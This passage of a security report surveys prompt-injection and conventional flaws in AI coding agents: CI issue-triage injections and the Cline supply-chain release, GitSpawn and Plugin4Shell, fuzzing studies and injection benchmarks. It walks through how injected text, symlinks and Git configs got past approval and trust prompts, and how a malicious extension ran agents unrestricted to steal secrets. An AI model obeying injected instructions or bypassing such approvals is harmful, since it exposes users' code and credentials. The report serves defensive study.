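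Some of the old features that Marzouk describes as becoming dangerous were dangerous already. A stranger's project could contain settings that ran a program, and editors began asking developers whether they trusted a project before acting on its contents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) mentions two flaws that bypassed this question years ago, in VS Code before version 1.63.1 and in JetBrains' editors before 2021.3.1.

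With an agent, the danger can arise after a developer has opened a project and answered the trust question, perhaps correctly. If the agent later reads a hostile web page and edits the settings, nothing triggers a second trust prompt. Marzouk advises developers to use these agents only with trusted projects and files, but a trusted project can receive hostile text at any time, such as in an issue. He also recommends checking web pages for hidden instructions before giving them to an agent, though few people will keep doing this. His advice to the products' makers is more promising. He recommends giving tools fewer permissions, running commands in a sandbox, and testing the tools for ordinary flaws such as path traversal and command injection.

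### Fixes, warnings and refusals

Vendors disagreed on whether such findings were vulnerabilities. Anthropic addressed the two IDEsaster findings for Claude Code with a security warning, which leaves developers to judge whether a project is unsafe from the information in the warning. Copilot and Kiro.dev had no CVE for the data leak, but this does not show that their vendors refused to fix it.

According to sarelta's summary in *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, researchers showed that indirect prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot's command-line version download and run malware without the user's approval. GitHub confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and said it might make the feature stricter in future.

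This is hard to reconcile with CVE-2025-53773, where Microsoft, GitHub's owner, patched a flaw that let injected text run commands without approval. The cases may differ in important ways, such as how much the user had already permitted. But a company deciding whether to use these tools can't assume that two reports of the same outcome will get the same response.

Researchers also kept finding old file-system weaknesses. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* that the security company Wiz had used symbolic links to bypass the approval step in six products. The path check Anthropic added to its Git server guards against the same technique.

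### Agents that read strangers' issues

Some projects run an agent in their build pipeline to sort new issues, label pull requests or write replies. The job can start as soon as a stranger opens an issue, and the stranger's text goes into the agent's prompt. The job may also hold secrets that let it change the repository or publish software. Nobody is watching it run, whereas a developer using an agent on their own machine could notice a strange request.

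The security company Aikido named this weakness PromptPwnd. According to The Hacker News, an attacker uses prompt injection against an agent connected to a vulnerable workflow in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs, or in GitLab's equivalent. The agent then uses the privileged tools it was given for its job, which can leak information or execute code. Pillar Security's attack on a Google Cloud project, covered in the previous section, also started from a public GitHub issue.

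Aikido researcher Rein Daelman says that "any repository using AI" for such work is at risk of prompt injection, leaked secrets and a compromised repository. He is right about prompt injection, since any agent that reads public issues can encounter hostile instructions. The other two risks depend on how the project set up the job. If the agent can only suggest a label and its job has no secrets, an attacker can at most get an issue mislabeled. The conventional flaw in PromptPwnd is therefore mostly one of permissions, because the workflow gives the same process both an attacker's text and a valuable credential.

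Attackers have also tried to reach agents by breaking into a pipeline first. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an AI agent targeted popular GitHub repositories. One repository used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the attacker replaced the project's AI configuration file with hostile instructions. Claude Code recognised the injection and refused within 82 seconds. Pillar says this was the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack in progress. The refusal is good evidence that a model can sometimes catch an injection that the pipeline let through, though it is only one case.

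Elsewhere in the campaign, the attacker compromised the pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and stole credentials for publishing editor extensions. The attacker then released a malicious VS Code extension that started the coding agents on developers' machines with as few restrictions as possible and told them to collect login keys and other secrets. In this chain, the conventional compromise came before the prompts to the victims' agents.

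### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to sort new issues in the project's GitHub repository. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan reports that the agent ran with broad privileges and that, until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could exploit a prompt injection flaw in this workflow to compromise Cline's production releases.

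Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies cache poisoning and badly designed credentials as the two conventional weaknesses that connected the job of sorting issues to the separate job of publishing releases. GitHub's pipelines can cache downloaded packages so that later jobs do not have to fetch them again. If a job exposed to strangers can influence the cache's contents, a trusted job may load an attacker's files from it.

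grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* describes how this applied to Cline. The nightly release job loaded packages from the cache, and it held the tokens for publishing Cline's command-line program and its editor extensions. The cache was therefore an indirect dependency of the kind that Wu and colleagues describe, except that it joined two automated jobs instead of two tools. Prompt injection got the attacker into the minor job, and the cache led from there to the important one.

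Khan discovered the chain in late December 2025 and published it on 9 February. Eight days later, someone else published an unauthorised release. Press accounts that treat the two events as one can mislead readers into crediting Khan with the attack or the attacker with the discovery.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, an unauthorised party used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The only change from the previous release was a script that ran during installation and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent.

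Snyk says the attacker "exploited the same flaw" that Khan had disclosed, but Khan says the exposure ended on 9 February. The most likely explanation is that somebody obtained the token while the workflow was vulnerable and that it still worked on 17 February. This fits grith's report that a botched replacement of Cline's credentials made matters worse. The maintainers have since removed the agent workflow from the pipeline, which closed that route of attack but could not revoke a token already taken.

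Cline published a corrected version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 am. According to the advisory that Miggo reproduces, it deprecated the bad version seven minutes later. It also revoked the token. grith reports that the monitoring company StepSecurity had flagged the bad version about 14 minutes after it appeared. If so, most of the eight hours passed after an outside company had noticed the problem.

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. In its headline, grith presents these as 4,000 compromised machines. The figure does not support that, because one machine can download a package more than once and automated systems download packages too. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

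The harm was limited. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* for Cline states that the incident did not involve the VS Code and JetBrains extensions, although grith says the attacker had also stolen the extension publishing tokens. The AI Incident Database records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. Cline stresses that the release delivered no malicious code, which is accurate as far as OpenClaw's own code goes. However, Cline's users still received an AI agent they had not asked for, and the attacker could have delivered any other program instead.

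Cline now publishes through OpenID Connect, with the pipeline proving its identity to npm for each release. This removes the long-lived token that the attacker used. OpenID Connect does not control what the release job loads before publishing, so the job still needs a package source that less trusted jobs cannot write to.

### Two flaws in September 2026 that needed no prompt injection

In September 2026, two security companies reported that they could run code through most well-known coding agents. Both reports concern how agents use Git, and neither attack involves misleading a model.

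Manifold Security, which had found the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome, published its report, GitSpawn, at the start of the month. When coding agents start, they use Git in the background to find out which files have changed. This is one of the routine Git operations that can run a command from a repository's configuration, and the agents left that configuration active. The command ran outside the agent's sandbox with the user's full permissions. The Hacker News counts eight flaws across seven command-line agents.

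The attack works only if the repository arrives with its configuration folder intact, for example in a shared archive or on a USB stick. Copying a repository from GitHub in the normal way does not transfer that folder's settings. If the folder is intact, there is little the developer can do to stop the attack. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the developer had agreed to trust the project, and in Qwen Code it ran before the developer had logged in.

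OpenAI published three CVEs on the same day for the same weakness in its Codex products, crediting three unrelated groups. An earlier Codex flaw, CVE-2025-61260, had a similar cause. At startup, the program ran the commands listed for MCP servers in a project's configuration without asking the user. A sandbox around the model's tool calls doesn't help in such cases, because the harness itself starts the command.

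The code-analysis company Sonar reported that in November 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running this Git check before the developer approved the project, but Manifold found that a June 2026 version again ran the check before approval. A fix that depends on the order of startup steps is easy to undo by accident because startup code changes often. Ignoring commands from an untrusted repository's configuration would be more reliable.

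AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI that lets an attacker replace a reviewed plug-in with different code.

Agents install plug-ins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each one. A marketplace can pin a plug-in to a commit, an exact snapshot of its code with a 40-character identifier. Someone reviews that snapshot once, and the agent should then install only that version, even if the plug-in's owner later changes the repository. The agents requested the pinned snapshot from Git but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation of the pinned version.

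*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small fix in which the agent compares the fetched code with the pin and stops if they differ. Four products from four companies lacked this check, which suggests that their developers all assumed Git would return exactly what they had requested.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing at the time, but the attacker must control the repository behind a plug-in the victim uses. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists the ways this could happen: a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account, or a repository that has changed hands. AIR's earlier research shows that the last is realistic. It describes repository takeovers that hijacked 925 skills already in use and affected 134,000 agents.

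AIR says a marketplace can block the main form of the attack by accepting plug-ins only from hosts that reject the trick it relies on, which in practice means GitHub. This does not protect Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different flaw. So the figure of "millions of agents" is better read as the number of people using the products than as the number an attacker could have reached.

AIR sells security products for plug-ins, and some of its claims are too broad. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although its own hijacked skills were an earlier one. It also says "no marketplace can fix" the flaw, but that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. The technical finding is better supported than these claims, since two vendors changed their products in response.

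AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. The table combines the patch statuses from the two September reports. The GitSpawn column is based on tests on 1 September, and the Plugin4Shell column is based on what Digital Matters could confirm on 27 September.

| Agent | GitSpawn and the matching Codex flaws | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Main route fixed by 2.1.196; a second route still open in 2.1.252 | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
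| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the command-line version; desktop versions also fixed | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Not listed | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Not listed | Google will not fix it |
| Cursor | Fixed | Not listed |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Not listed |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build | No fix yet | Not listed |

Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June, and told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring Gemini CLI. Anyone still running the old program needs to replace it. The situation is harder for Copilot users, because GitHub's documentation describes pinned plug-ins as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

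Anthropic released its fix on 16 June without mentioning it in the release notes, whereas OpenAI's public changelog includes a change for checking plug-in versions. By 18 September, none of the four companies had published an advisory and Plugin4Shell had no CVE number, so organisations that rely on CVE alerts to decide when to update would have received none. Digital Matters advises organisations to restrict who can add plug-in sources and to track the repositories their pins refer to. These measures also help users of the two products that have no patch.

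## How these flaws are found and how common they are

People found many of the flaws covered so far by reading the code of one product or trying the same trick on several. University researchers have also built programs that search collections of agents, and these searches supply much of the published data on how common the flaws are. One program confirmed flaws in 19 of 20 agents, while another confirmed 106 flaws in almost 40,000 repositories of MCP servers. The difference probably reflects how the researchers chose their samples and what they counted more than how safe the software is.

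### From a dangerous function to an ordinary request

Testers of conventional software often use fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer for an image viewer can change random bytes in a picture, but random changes to a sentence are much less useful because they seldom make an agent choose a different tool.

AgentFuzz, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), gets around this by starting at the dangerous end of the program and working back towards the user:

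1. It scans the agent's code for sinks, such as functions that run text as code, query a database or fetch a web address.
2. It traces function calls backwards from each sink to find the tools that lead there.
3. It gives the names along that path to a language model, which writes a request that should make the agent use the tool. Developers usually name a tool after its job, so the names are a good guide.
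4. It runs the agent on the request and records how far the run got. If the agent picked another tool, AgentFuzz rewrites the task. If the agent picked the right tool but a condition in the code turned the data away, AgentFuzz changes the part of the request that becomes the tool's argument.
5. When a run reaches the sink, it sends a harmless test value and reports a flaw only if the value arrives there in a form that the sink would act on.

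The last step does the most to make the count reliable. LLMSmith, an older tool, reports each path it finds from a public function to a sink as a suspected flaw. On the same 20 agents, it found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. In many of the false alarms, an outsider could not influence the data at the sink, or the developer had added a check that LLMSmith did not detect. AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws with no false alarms, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable.

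The number of flaws AgentFuzz missed is harder to determine. Its reported recall of 97% is measured only against flaws that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith found. The researchers also reviewed 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and one was vulnerable. The agents had 828 sinks, so the same rate across all of them would mean about ten missed flaws. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but it suggests that recall could be well below 97%. In the missed case, the agent stored the attacker's text and used it only in a later exchange.

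ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues used to study flaws that span several tools, looks for this kind of delayed effect. It starts with a tool that contains a sink and works backwards through the other tools that could supply its data, either directly or through a file or database. It then revises its request to the agent until the agent calls the tools in the intended order.

That revision is necessary because agents often take another route. In a sample of 200 tool sequences, the first version of a request led the agent through the whole sequence in 27% of runs, and the revised version did so in 95%. Wu and colleagues had the agent's source code and a log of every attempt. An attacker who leaves text on a web page would usually have neither, so the results show that an agent can follow a dangerous sequence, but not how likely such an attacker is to make it do so.

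These methods depend on a list of functions that programmers already know are dangerous. They are unlikely to find a flaw like GitHub Copilot's ability to turn off its own approval prompts, because a search for dangerous functions does not show what an editor will later do with a file.

### What the automated searches found

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the LLMSmith study, is now mainly of historical interest. It examined 11 frameworks for building applications on language models and found 20 flaws, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The framework developers confirmed 17. Most of the flaws arose, like the CSV Agent flaw in Flowise, because the software ran model-written code without adequate protection.

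The researchers also attacked 51 applications and succeeded against 17. They had the source code for 24 of the applications, which they found by searching GitHub for calls to functions they already knew to be flawed, and they succeeded against 58.3% of these. They found the other 27, whose code they could not see, by searching app markets for similar descriptions, and succeeded against 11.1%. Because they selected many of the applications for using flawed functions, the overall result does not show that a third of such applications were vulnerable at the time.

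Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the advantage of seeing the code. That must be part of it, but the first group was also selected for containing a known flaw, whereas at least nine applications in the second group could not run code at all. The combined rate of one third mostly reflects how many applications of each kind the researchers happened to include. (Two applications avoided the problem by running the model's Python in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.)

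Researchers used AgentFuzz to test 20 open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. Seven of the flaws were in one agent, Bisheng. All 20 agents had more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and the researchers chose agents that offered a web service because these are more exposed. The paper's abstract reports 23 CVE numbers, but a later passage gives 27.

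AgentFuzz assumes that the attacker is a malicious user of the agent, so it does not test whether text on a web page or in a file could trigger the same flaws. It also notes that developers often relied on telling the model to reject dangerous requests, even where they could have added a check in code. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, was one example.

ChainFuzzer found its 365 flaws in another 20 popular open-source agents, which had 998 tools between them. Wu and colleagues reached 225 through a user's request and the other 140 through outside content or stored data. Only the second group, about 38% of the total, matches the usual description of indirect prompt injection. Command injection was the largest category with 121 flaws, followed by SSRF with 97, code execution with 79, SQL injection with 45 and template injection with 23.

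The total may also overstate the repair work needed. The agents had 199 tools with a reachable sink, so some of the 365 flaws must end in the same tool. A check inside that tool could fix several of them at once.

The choice of model also limits how many flaws the tests find. The researchers used GPT-4o, which was already old when they published in March 2026. In a test on 100 of the confirmed flaws, a plain test input took effect in 18% of 500 trials, partly because the model refused or altered it. ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws with its component for handling refusals and 132 without it. A stronger model may reveal more flaws because it would plan more reliably, as Wu and colleagues expect, but a newer model might also refuse more of the tests. The flaws stay in the agent's tools whichever model is used, so a developer who later switches models could expose them again.

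*VIPER-MCP* (May 2026) has by far the largest sample, with 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers. Its tool looks for command injection, SSRF and path traversal, and confirms each suspected flaw by getting a real agent to trigger it. It found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers when the paper came out. Even if every flaw was in a different repository, only about one repository in 376 had one of them.

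That ratio is no better an estimate of risk than ChainFuzzer's 19 out of 20. A scan of this size gives equal weight to small personal projects and servers with thousands of users. The count also excludes flaws that others had already reported and tools whose stated purpose is to run commands. ChainFuzzer does not seem to exclude such tools, since the main example in its paper ends with a tool meant to run files.

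### Old flaws behind a new interface

In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) studied how much protection an agent adds when the software behind it has a known flaw. They collected 44 documented flaws from 12 families of web applications and confirmed that each could be exploited directly. They then built interfaces that let an agent use the same applications. The interface designers worked from ordinary tasks and never saw the flaws, so they could not design around them.

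With the standard interface, 91% of the flaws remained exploitable through the agent. Most of the exceptions had structural causes, such as an attack needing an operation that the interface did not offer. The agent itself did not prevent any attack that a script could carry out through the same interface, and in one case it supplied steps the attacker had left out.

In Yang and Hu's tests, the share of exploitable flaws ranged from 39% to 95% depending on the interface, while changing the agent shifted it by at most 4.5 percentage points. Models differed widely in the TicketOracle experiment. The results may differ because Yang and Hu counted a flaw as exploitable if any one of several attempts succeeded, and because many of their attacks used ordinary business operations, which look less suspicious than a request for an internal address.

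The study found that developers' choice of operations and arguments matters more than their choice of model. However, some of the stricter interfaces also prevented legitimate tasks. The 91% does not measure how common flaws are, because every application in the test had one. The study also excluded indirect prompt injection, so its attacker is again a malicious user.

### Flaws that somebody had already reported

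Other researchers have started from public records. At a software engineering conference in November 2025, Shen, Dai and colleagues presented *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a study of 221 reported flaws in the 50 agent applications with the most stars on GitHub. They searched the CVE database, the projects' advisories and the discussions on GitHub, where developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a record of it.

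The most common cause, behind 52 of the 221 flaws, was passing a model's output to a tool without adequate filtering. These are the flaws that can complete the chains in this report. But 95 flaws were in the user interface and had much the same causes as flaws in any other web application, such as missing permission checks. Of the 28 flaws that let a script run in the browser, only three involved a script written by the model.

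Shen and colleagues classify 82 of the flaws, or 37.1%, as specific to agents. Not all of these require prompt injection. Some are in the components that collect documents for the model. For example, an attacker can make a component that reads a website's list of pages fetch an internal address, without a model writing or choosing anything.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test, counting a flaw only if an attack on it must involve an action by the model, such as writing code, choosing a tool or producing output that other software processes. Five researchers manually reviewed 2,888 recorded flaws in 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Only 116 had to do with language models, and 41 passed the test.

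In the study by Ma and colleagues, 1.4% of flaws need the model, while in the other study nearly a quarter involve unfiltered model output reaching a tool. The main reason for the difference is probably that Ma and colleagues included a much wider range of software, such as libraries for loading model files, where an attacker needs no prompt. They also left out cases with too little evidence. Both figures can be correct, but a company can't use either to work out what proportion of the flaws in its own agents need a model.

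| Study | Sample | Where the attack text comes from | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | Mostly a user's prompt | Ways to run code or reach files through the framework |
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents with a web service | A user's prompt | Previously unknown flaws with a confirmed effect |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 popular agents | A user's prompt or outside content | Reproducible flaws, most needing several tools |
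| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP server repositories | Any text that the agent processes | Previously unknown flaws of three kinds |
| Security Debt | The 50 most-starred agent applications | Varies, and many flaws need no model | Flaws already reported by anyone |
| Ma and colleagues | 230 components in a bug bounty programme | Varies | Recorded flaws that need an action by the model |

These totals can't meaningfully be added together or treated as a growth trend. The rise from 20 to 34 to 365 coincides with better tools and a broader definition of a flaw. Popular open-source projects appear repeatedly because researchers can read their code. Commercial agents running inside companies, which may hold the most valuable data, are almost absent.

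### What a CVE record leaves out

A CVE record usually names the weakness in the software that needs a patch. The record for Semantic Kernel's download function, for example, describes a path traversal flaw. This is sensible for the developer, but a search for "prompt injection" can miss flaws that injected text can reach. A record labelled "code injection" may look the same whether the code came from a model or a web form.

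About two thirds of the 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues identified carried one of four conventional labels for injection. The researchers had to read descriptions, demonstrations and patches to find out what role the model played. In 20 cases, the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated. Seven flaws involved database queries, seven involved the model's choice of a tool or that tool's arguments, and seven arose when software displayed or parsed the model's output.

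Some vulnerability records list the wrong type of flaw. Shen and colleagues found that the record for CVE-2024-23752 listed missing authorisation when the flaw was code injection. They replaced the 58 official categories in their data with 14 of their own.

Even the number of CVEs can mislead. The security company JFrog published a flaw in Vanna, a tool that turns questions into database queries, as CVE-2024-5565. The LLMSmith paper lists a code execution flaw in Vanna as CVE-2024-5826. The two identifiers probably refer to the same flaw, in which case a count of CVEs would include it twice. One CVE can also cover several attacks, as CVE-2025-53773 does for GitHub Copilot.

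Severity scores are also a weak basis for comparison, since Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed on the scores for both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. CVSS has no dedicated field for the chance that a model will follow an injected instruction, so two flaws can have the same score even if one works against nearly every model and the other against very few.

Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of the flaws needing a model were critical, a much higher share than in their comparison groups. The abstract and the main text give different figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. A simpler explanation than the involvement of a model is that nearly half of these flaws let an attacker run code, which generally receives a high severity score in any kind of software. In the Security Debt data, code injection averaged 9.24, compared with 7.89 for all flaws.

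### When developers call it a feature

Developers sometimes reject a vulnerability report because the software is doing what they built it to do. A developer of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, responded to a report about its database tool by writing, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL." The developer held that people who build applications on the framework are responsible for using the feature safely. A Langflow developer wrote that administrators should not let clients execute code, and doubted that even a sandbox would be enough.

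These developers have a point. MetaGPT is an agent that writes and tests software, and it can't test a program without running it. If every tool that can run code counts as vulnerable, the word stops being useful. But the LlamaIndex developer's answer works only if downstream users understand the risk and have a practical way to limit it, such as restricting the database account's permissions, and many will keep the default settings.

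Of the 221 flaws in the Security Debt study, developers acted on 133 within 60 days and on another 26 later, but had done nothing about the other 62. Of the 159 flaws they acted on, 43 were still exploitable, and more than half of these involved unfiltered model output reaching a tool.

The attempted fix was often a filter that blocked some dangerous inputs and missed others. LangChain's PALChain component answers mathematical questions by running Python code written by a model. Its developers kept adding forbidden names to its filter, and researchers kept finding attacks that didn't use them, as they later did with Semantic Kernel's blocklist. LangChain eventually moved PALChain to a package for experimental code, which warned users more clearly but did not make the component safe to run on a stranger's request.

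In 17 of the 43 failed cases, developers had done nothing beyond a warning or a move of this kind, so a record could list a flaw as addressed even though the attack still worked. When Ma and colleagues had AI repair tools patch the flaws in their collection, many of the patches also fell short, passing either the security tests or the tests of normal function but not both.

### How many attacks have been real?

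Researchers did nearly all the work described so far in this section in a laboratory, on software they had installed themselves. Confirming a flaw this way shows that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal has tried it.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a list of incidents. It analyses 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026, and uses "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware once a model processes them. It divides an attack into seven stages, from getting the prompt into the model's context to the final damage. According to its stage-by-stage totals, 22 cases went through at least four stages, though the abstract gives 21 and the introduction gives at least 15.

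The collection includes both studies and incidents, but most entries are demonstrations by researchers, such as Greshake and colleagues' work on Bing Chat, Johann Rehberger's takeover of a DeepSeek account, and EchoLeak. None of these was a criminal attack. Brodt and colleagues describe Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, as the first case with real financial impact. In November 2024, somebody persuaded it to hand over $47,000. But this was not an ordinary theft, because Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to talk the agent out of its prize money.

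Brodt and colleagues do not record which cases involved a conventional flaw. The DeepSeek takeover and EchoLeak clearly did. The GitHub Copilot flaw arguably did too, as did two other cases:

- CurXecute bypassed the approval step in the Cursor editor and ended in code execution.
- ForcedLeak sent customer data out of Salesforce's Agentforce through an expired web domain that was still on the list of permitted ones. Anyone could buy the domain for $5.

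That makes between two and five of the 36, although a closer look at the other cases might add some. In most of those, the agent seems to have used tools and permissions it already had. A few, such as ArtPrompt, only made a model produce forbidden text and involved no tool. The number is low partly because the researchers studied attacks that work through the model and excluded traditional software exploits that do not start with a prompt.

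Brodt and colleagues also see a steady increase in the number of stages over time. They have only three cases from 2023, so the trend is uncertain. Researchers and journalists may also have become more interested in elaborate attacks, and a new simple attack would now get little attention.

At least three cases from earlier sections involved real attackers: the port scanning of April 2026, the Trivy campaign and the unauthorised Cline release. All three involved conventional weaknesses, but only the Cline release seems to have followed the full chain from a stranger's text through a software weakness to a harmful result, and that connection is an inference.

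For many other flaws, including EchoLeak and the file-transfer flaw in Semantic Kernel, the public record lists no known exploitation. This is only mildly reassuring, because some of these assessments date from the first days after publication and may be out of date. An attack could also have happened before anyone knew what to look for.

Measuring real attacks would require information that companies rarely keep together. A scan of the web can count hidden instructions aimed at agents, but many of them may never reach an agent with a flawed tool. A server's logs may show the command that did the damage but not the web page or issue the model read beforehand. An investigator could then correctly report command injection or a stolen key and never learn that a model was involved.

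## Hardening the model and checking what it emits

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same fix. The two look alike because in both, an outsider supplies data and a computer treats it as instructions. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and now rare on websites. According to David C, it peaked around 2010, when many sites depended on a database and few had protected it. A decade of breaches then pushed developers towards safer defaults.

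### Why the SQL repair fails at the prompt

That repair is the parameterised query, which locks in the query's structure before any values go in. A visitor can then type anything into a search box, even SQL, and the database will only look for records that match it. This works because the database handles instructions and data differently.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate could hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The developer can tell the system's instruction from the CV's text, but the model receives both in the same form.

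Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, mark the passages that are data, or scan incoming text for signs of an attack. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, which is why he calls models inherently confusable deputies. He accepts that some of these methods make attacks harder, but he warns buyers about any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. An organisation has to manage the risk for as long as it uses the system, and if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for the job.

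His argument rules out the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give. How often attacks will succeed still has to be measured, and a model that failed against one attempt in a billion would be safe enough for many purposes.

The comparison with SQL fails only at the prompt, which cannot be parameterised. In an exploit chain, text crosses a second boundary when the model's output reaches a tool. The tool passes it to a database, a command line or a template engine, all of which can keep code and data apart. If an attacker influences the order number that a model supplies, a parameterised query still treats it as a value, as it would if a visitor had typed it. Developers can often build equivalent protection into the tools that a model calls.

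### How often models give way

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. British and American government institutes and several model developers helped create the benchmark. Gray Swan took attacks from its public competitions, kept 1,804 that worked well across different models, and used them in 37 scenarios that involve coding, calling tools or operating a graphical interface. An attack succeeds if the model does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting files.

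With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, those rates rose to 1.0% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, with a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking filters and the other models through their public interfaces, but that difference probably does not account for a gap this large.

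OpenAI's own tests also found single-attempt success rates in the low percentages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models Terra and Luna. Indirect injection, which most exploit chains rely on, was therefore harder to resist. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks and scenarios, so their figures don't show which company's models are more resistant.

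Anthropic acknowledges that a model can do well against a fixed collection of attacks and still fall for new ones. Gray Swan therefore also built Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

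The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning. Probes, an extra safeguard, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
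| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31) | 86.9% (40) | 34.1% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

On the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3% of coding cases, but the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. The ranking of the models also changed. Sonnet 5 resisted both versions of Shade better than Opus 5 did, so a developer can't assume that the more capable model is safer.

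The two Fable rows partly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags. In Fable 5.1's test against the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, including all those that led to a successful attack. The lack of successes among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left it with easier ones. The practical problem for developers is that a safeguard against one kind of misuse can send an injected instruction to a weaker model.

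Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, and it is right that few attackers could train against the exact scenario they plan to attack. But the benchmark is too lenient on the model, because its attacks have to make the model do something conspicuously harmful. In a chain like the one in Semantic Kernel, the model only has to copy an odd city name into a search, and the software carries out the rest of the attack. A model that resists the first kind of request may not resist the second.

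Browser tests gave the best results. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that checks the model's tool calls. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both separately. But the attacks in this test came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to get past the two classifiers.

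### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Sol's rate of 3.77%, an attacker would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. At 0.1%, an attacker would need roughly 700 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, which usually helps the defender. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Attacks seem to succeed quickly in some situations and hardly ever in others, so the average overstates what repeated attempts can achieve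 in the hardest situations and understates the risk to a company whose agent is in an easy one.

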